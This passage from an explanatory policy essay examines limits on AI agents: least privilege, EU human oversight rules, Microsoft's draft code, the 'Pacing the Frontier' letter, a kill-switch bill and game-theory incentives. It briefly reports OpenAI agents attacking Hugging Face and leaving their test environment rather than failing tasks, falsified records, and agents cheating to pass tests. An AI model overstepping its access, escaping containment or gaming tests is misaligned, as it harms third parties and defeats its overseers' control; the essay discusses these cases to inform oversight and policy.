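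If this continues and operators keep agents' permissions and workloads the same, capability will be what differs most between this year's incidents and next year's. But operators are also likely to give agents more access and more work, which will make it hard to separate the effects of the three changes.

The growth rate is better established than the exact time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the estimated human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

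A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon does not mean a tenfold increase in ability or danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress also varies between kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful.

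Time horizons may be much shorter in everyday work too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap that large is a reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon work alone for months. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an agent can easily check whether a break-in has worked, and METR finds the fastest progress on tasks where success is easy to check.

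### Which measures each view favours

People who hold these views would spend effort on different measures, although few of the measures exclude one another.

| Main concern | Measures it favours |
|---|---|
| Capability | Withholding dangerous abilities, capping computing power, slowing development |
| Power and access | Least privilege, monitoring, legal liability for AI companies |
| Misuse by people | Checks on who uses dangerous abilities, better defences against fraud and attacks |
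| Gradual loss of control | Keeping the staff, skills and legal rights needed to reverse a delegation |
| Weak and unreliable systems | More reliable models, tests for the particular job, limits on use where errors are costly |

Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies are organised, because known security methods do not help if a company fails to use them. They also want funding for research on control and for turning existing research into usable tools. Much of this is compatible with restriction by default, since sandboxes and narrow permissions limit access.

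The main disagreement is over whether to withhold capability from the public. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, so that it can absorb attacks and recover from them. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that misuse is a real risk but point out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military conflict.

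The comparison with nuclear weapons also supports restrictions, since governments accepted their drawbacks because they thought the danger justified them. Whether a particular AI ability justifies similar drawbacks depends on how much damage it could do and how quickly defenders could adapt. Defenders adapt faster in software than in biology, so the case for withholding help with making a pathogen is much stronger than the case for withholding a tool that finds software flaws, even if most people who asked for help with pathogens would be honest researchers.

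## What laboratories, governments and the public have accepted as defaults

Governments and AI companies agree more about limiting what agents can access than about limiting how capable AI becomes. Several governments now recommend least privilege for agents, and leading developers have built some form of it into their products. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have asked in a joint letter for the means to slow the growth of AI capability, but not for anyone to start slowing it. Such agreement is evidence of what informed people judge sensible, but it does not show that a measure works, because people can adopt one another's rules without testing them.

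### Least privilege in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting that Singapore hosted in May. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The main report lists research priorities, and a companion report on agents sets out ten principles, beginning with least privilege.

The companion report applies the principle more strictly than most software does. An agent's access should change with its task, and someone has to explicitly authorise any additional access, so the agent can't rely on broad permissions granted at installation. The report divides the work among three groups.

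| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Tie permissions to the task instead of to the agent, rule some actions out entirely, and check and rate-limit the use of tools so that attempts to gain more access show up |
| Deployers | Fit the limits to their own setting, require new authorisation for anything outside them, and avoid giving the agent excessive access to the host machine |
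| Cloud platforms | Supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks |

Whoever controls the finished product should enforce the agent's isolation. If an online shop buys a ready-made coding agent, the agent's developer should do this. If the shop assembles its own agent and runs it on a rented server, the shop and the cloud company share the job. Many people now run OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in a similar way. Huawei Cloud has warned that OpenClaw runs directly on the host with the user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent also controls the machine.

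The contributors call least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus on agents, but they describe their findings as exploratory. They drew partly on companies' own documentation and treated a practice's adoption by several companies as a sign of convergence. Such adoption shows that the practice is feasible, but experiments such as Alhindi's are better evidence that it prevents harm.

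### Guidance on agents and Europe's duty of human oversight

Government guidance on agents mostly favors similar limits. Singapore's media and technology regulator tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent. China's industry ministry recommends least privilege and tells deployers not to run agents with administrator rights. The country's internet regulator wants a central register that shows who developed each agent and what it can do. The US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on standards for agents in 2026 and has suggested different levels of trust for agents in different settings. As of July, none of these governments had made least privilege for agents an enforceable rule.

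The European Union requires human oversight by law for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The oversight has to match the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so the Act does not generally require a person to approve every action.

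The Act originally set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 would miss some of the cases that least privilege is meant for, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. The shop's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk even with the password to the live database, while a tool that ranks job applicants would, even if it could open only their applications. Article 14 also sets no standard for how many errors the overseer must catch. A company could provide the training and the stop button and still rely on someone who approves half of the bad requests, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did when they saw only a short description. The Singapore companion report comes closer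 to what the experiments support, recommending approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions and displays that don't overload reviewers.

### Microsoft's code and Nadella's insiders

Microsoft has proposed one default for how its models should behave and another for how companies should contain them. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to guide the company's own models from 2027. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

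In July, OpenAI's agents did the opposite of what Microsoft's draft code asks when they attacked Hugging Face instead of giving up on tasks they could not solve. But a code changes how a model tends to behave only if training instills it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, assumes that training may fail. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he argues that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control without being malicious. Companies already give such employees an identity, limit their privileges and log their activity. Nadella wants companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" by keeping the controls on access and actions outside the model.

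Nadella's seven principles include assuming that a model is compromised and containing it from the start. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, no model should check its own work, and every meaningful action should leave a record that nobody can alter. This last principle would have guarded against the falsified records that METR's investigators found at OpenAI. Nadella also warns that using one opaque model to watch another may produce "nested black boxes".

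If the shop's agent cannot finish a repair without the customer database, the draft code would have it report failure, while under Nadella's approach the agent would have no access to the password. Nadella's approach is more dependable as long as someone sets the limits correctly. Microsoft does not always set them correctly for its customers, as the default network setting of Azure SRE Agent shows.

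Other developers' defaults are similarly mixed. By default, OpenAI's Codex has no network access and can edit files only in the active workspace. Claude Code has moved from asking about each change to having a classifier review most actions. Companies seem to have accepted limits on what agents can access more readily than constant human approval of what agents do within those limits. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue but may also reflect what customers will tolerate.

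### What the Pacing the Frontier letter asks for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text. The signatories ask the US government to support work with other countries on technical and institutional tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want these tools ready in case AI systems begin to speed up AI research so much that people cannot understand or control the results.

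The letter's signatories are therefore asking for a brake, as Carlsmith does in his case for restraint, and not for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (quoted in Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their views vary, though. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thinks companies and countries must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

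The letter's signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. Pachocki went further in September, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

An early count that thezvi cites gives a rough idea of how widespread support was.

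| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The total later rose to 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog. These shares don't measure opinion inside the companies, because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn, the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and employees who didn't sign may never have seen the letter. The signatures are better evidence that people with a financial interest in fast progress and access to unreleased models are worried about that progress.

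Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks the letter is too mild. He objects, among other things, that it presents security measures and stronger oversight as benefits of extra time, although he expects neither to constrain a system that can improve itself. If he is right, restraining AI development would help only if people used the time to solve alignment or kept the restraint in place permanently.

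### A bill to require an off switch

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress on 23 July that would require one kind of control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

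These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also lists the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system. In the bill text that Lieu released, throttling is only one of the graduated responses that the Department of Homeland Security must consider when it writes the rules.

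Once the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order a company to act. The company could ask the department to reconsider and could go to court, but a request to reconsider would not suspend the order. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just qualified, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the system. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it shut down its main product.

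The bill's definition of a covered incident includes ten deaths or $100 million of damage from unintended conduct, and also any case in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, the second criterion could include a customer's coding agent that cheats to pass a test. But the incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that its sponsors cite. This is open to dispute, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment.

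The bill would also keep letting companies release AI systems by default, without first showing that they were safe. The government would have to establish that something had gone wrong before it intervened. In late November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

### Why companies may loosen limits they would rather keep

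Suppose two companies sell similar agents, and each can keep strict limits on its agents or loosen them to release products sooner. The invented payoffs below are monthly profits minus the expected cost of accidents, with company A's listed first.

| | B keeps limits | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps limits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A loosens | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B keeps its limits, company A earns 4 by loosening its own and 3 by keeping them. If B loosens, A earns 2 by loosening and 1 by keeping its limits. A therefore does better by loosening, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both loosen and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both kept their limits. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the leading companies as being in this position.

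A rule with inspections could change these payoffs. If inspectors catch a company that loosens with probability q, and it then pays a fine F, loosening costs it qF on average. Keeping the limits becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

q × F > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 2, or twice what a company gains by loosening.

Verification could help even without fines, if each company keeps its limits only while it can see the other doing so. A company that cheats gains 1 a month until its rival notices after n months and loosens too. From then on it loses 1 a month, because both earn 2 instead of 3. If the company values each month's profit at a fraction d of the previous month's, cheating does not pay when

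d^n > 1/2

A rival has to notice a breach within six months when the discount factor d is 0.9, and within one month when it is 0.7. A company that expects a short lead to settle the whole race cares little about later profits, so agreements among such companies need very fast inspection or large penalties.

The legislators behind frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California have called on AI companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing development that third parties can verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). A limit on computing power would be easier to verify than a sandboxing rule, because a company can change an agent's permissions in seconds.

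Not every limit creates this dilemma. A shop that adopts least privilege protects its own database, whatever other shops do. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training and testing after the 2026 incidents without waiting for an agreement. The dilemma is worst when the company that accepts a limit bears most of the burden and others get most of the benefit, as with slowing the development of more capable models. This may be why least privilege has spread much faster than restraint in development.

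### The case against strict rules

One objection to a slowdown is that it would be very expensive. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to AI. Companies and policymakers in the United States also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, since its open-weight models are closing the gap. Both are much stronger objections to stopping development in one country than to requiring a sandbox, which lets a company keep building and selling more capable models.

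Controls may also help sales. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports Lieu's bill, arguing that companies that can monitor and stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. The Singapore contributors also see doubts about agents' reliability and security as a barrier to adoption. This argument is plausible for safeguards that customers can see and value, but it doesn't apply to withholding an ability they want to buy.

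Another worry is that governments will misuse the power to shut down AI systems. Nolan describes the Trump administration as having restricted and selectively released advanced models for two months with few rules and little transparency. This might lead some people to oppose a law granting that power, but the government cut off Anthropic's models in June without one. A law that defines the grounds for a shutdown order and lets a court review it could restrain officials as well as companies.

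Strict rules can also become permanent by accident. One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" promised to oppose an endless pause and a bureaucracy of "unachievable gates". This danger is real if a rule demands proof of safety without defining what would count as proof. Specifying the test a company has to pass makes the danger much smaller.

### What polls ask about

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in a poll published in October, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down.

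The AP-NORC result shows dissatisfaction with the pace of AI, but people may think AI is advancing too fast because of jobs, fake videos or electricity prices, and each concern would call for a different policy. The shutdown result is more directly about restriction, though an off switch for somebody else's system is easy to support when the question doesn't mention its possible downsides.

Pollsters rarely ask about sandboxes, permissions or how much an agent should do without approval. A more useful question would describe a task and the drawback of a restriction, such as whether people would accept an assistant that took twice as long to book a holiday because it had to check with them before each payment. How people use agents is some evidence of which restrictions they accept, but it only covers those who already use them. A programmer who often lets Claude Code run without manual approval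 may still tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast.
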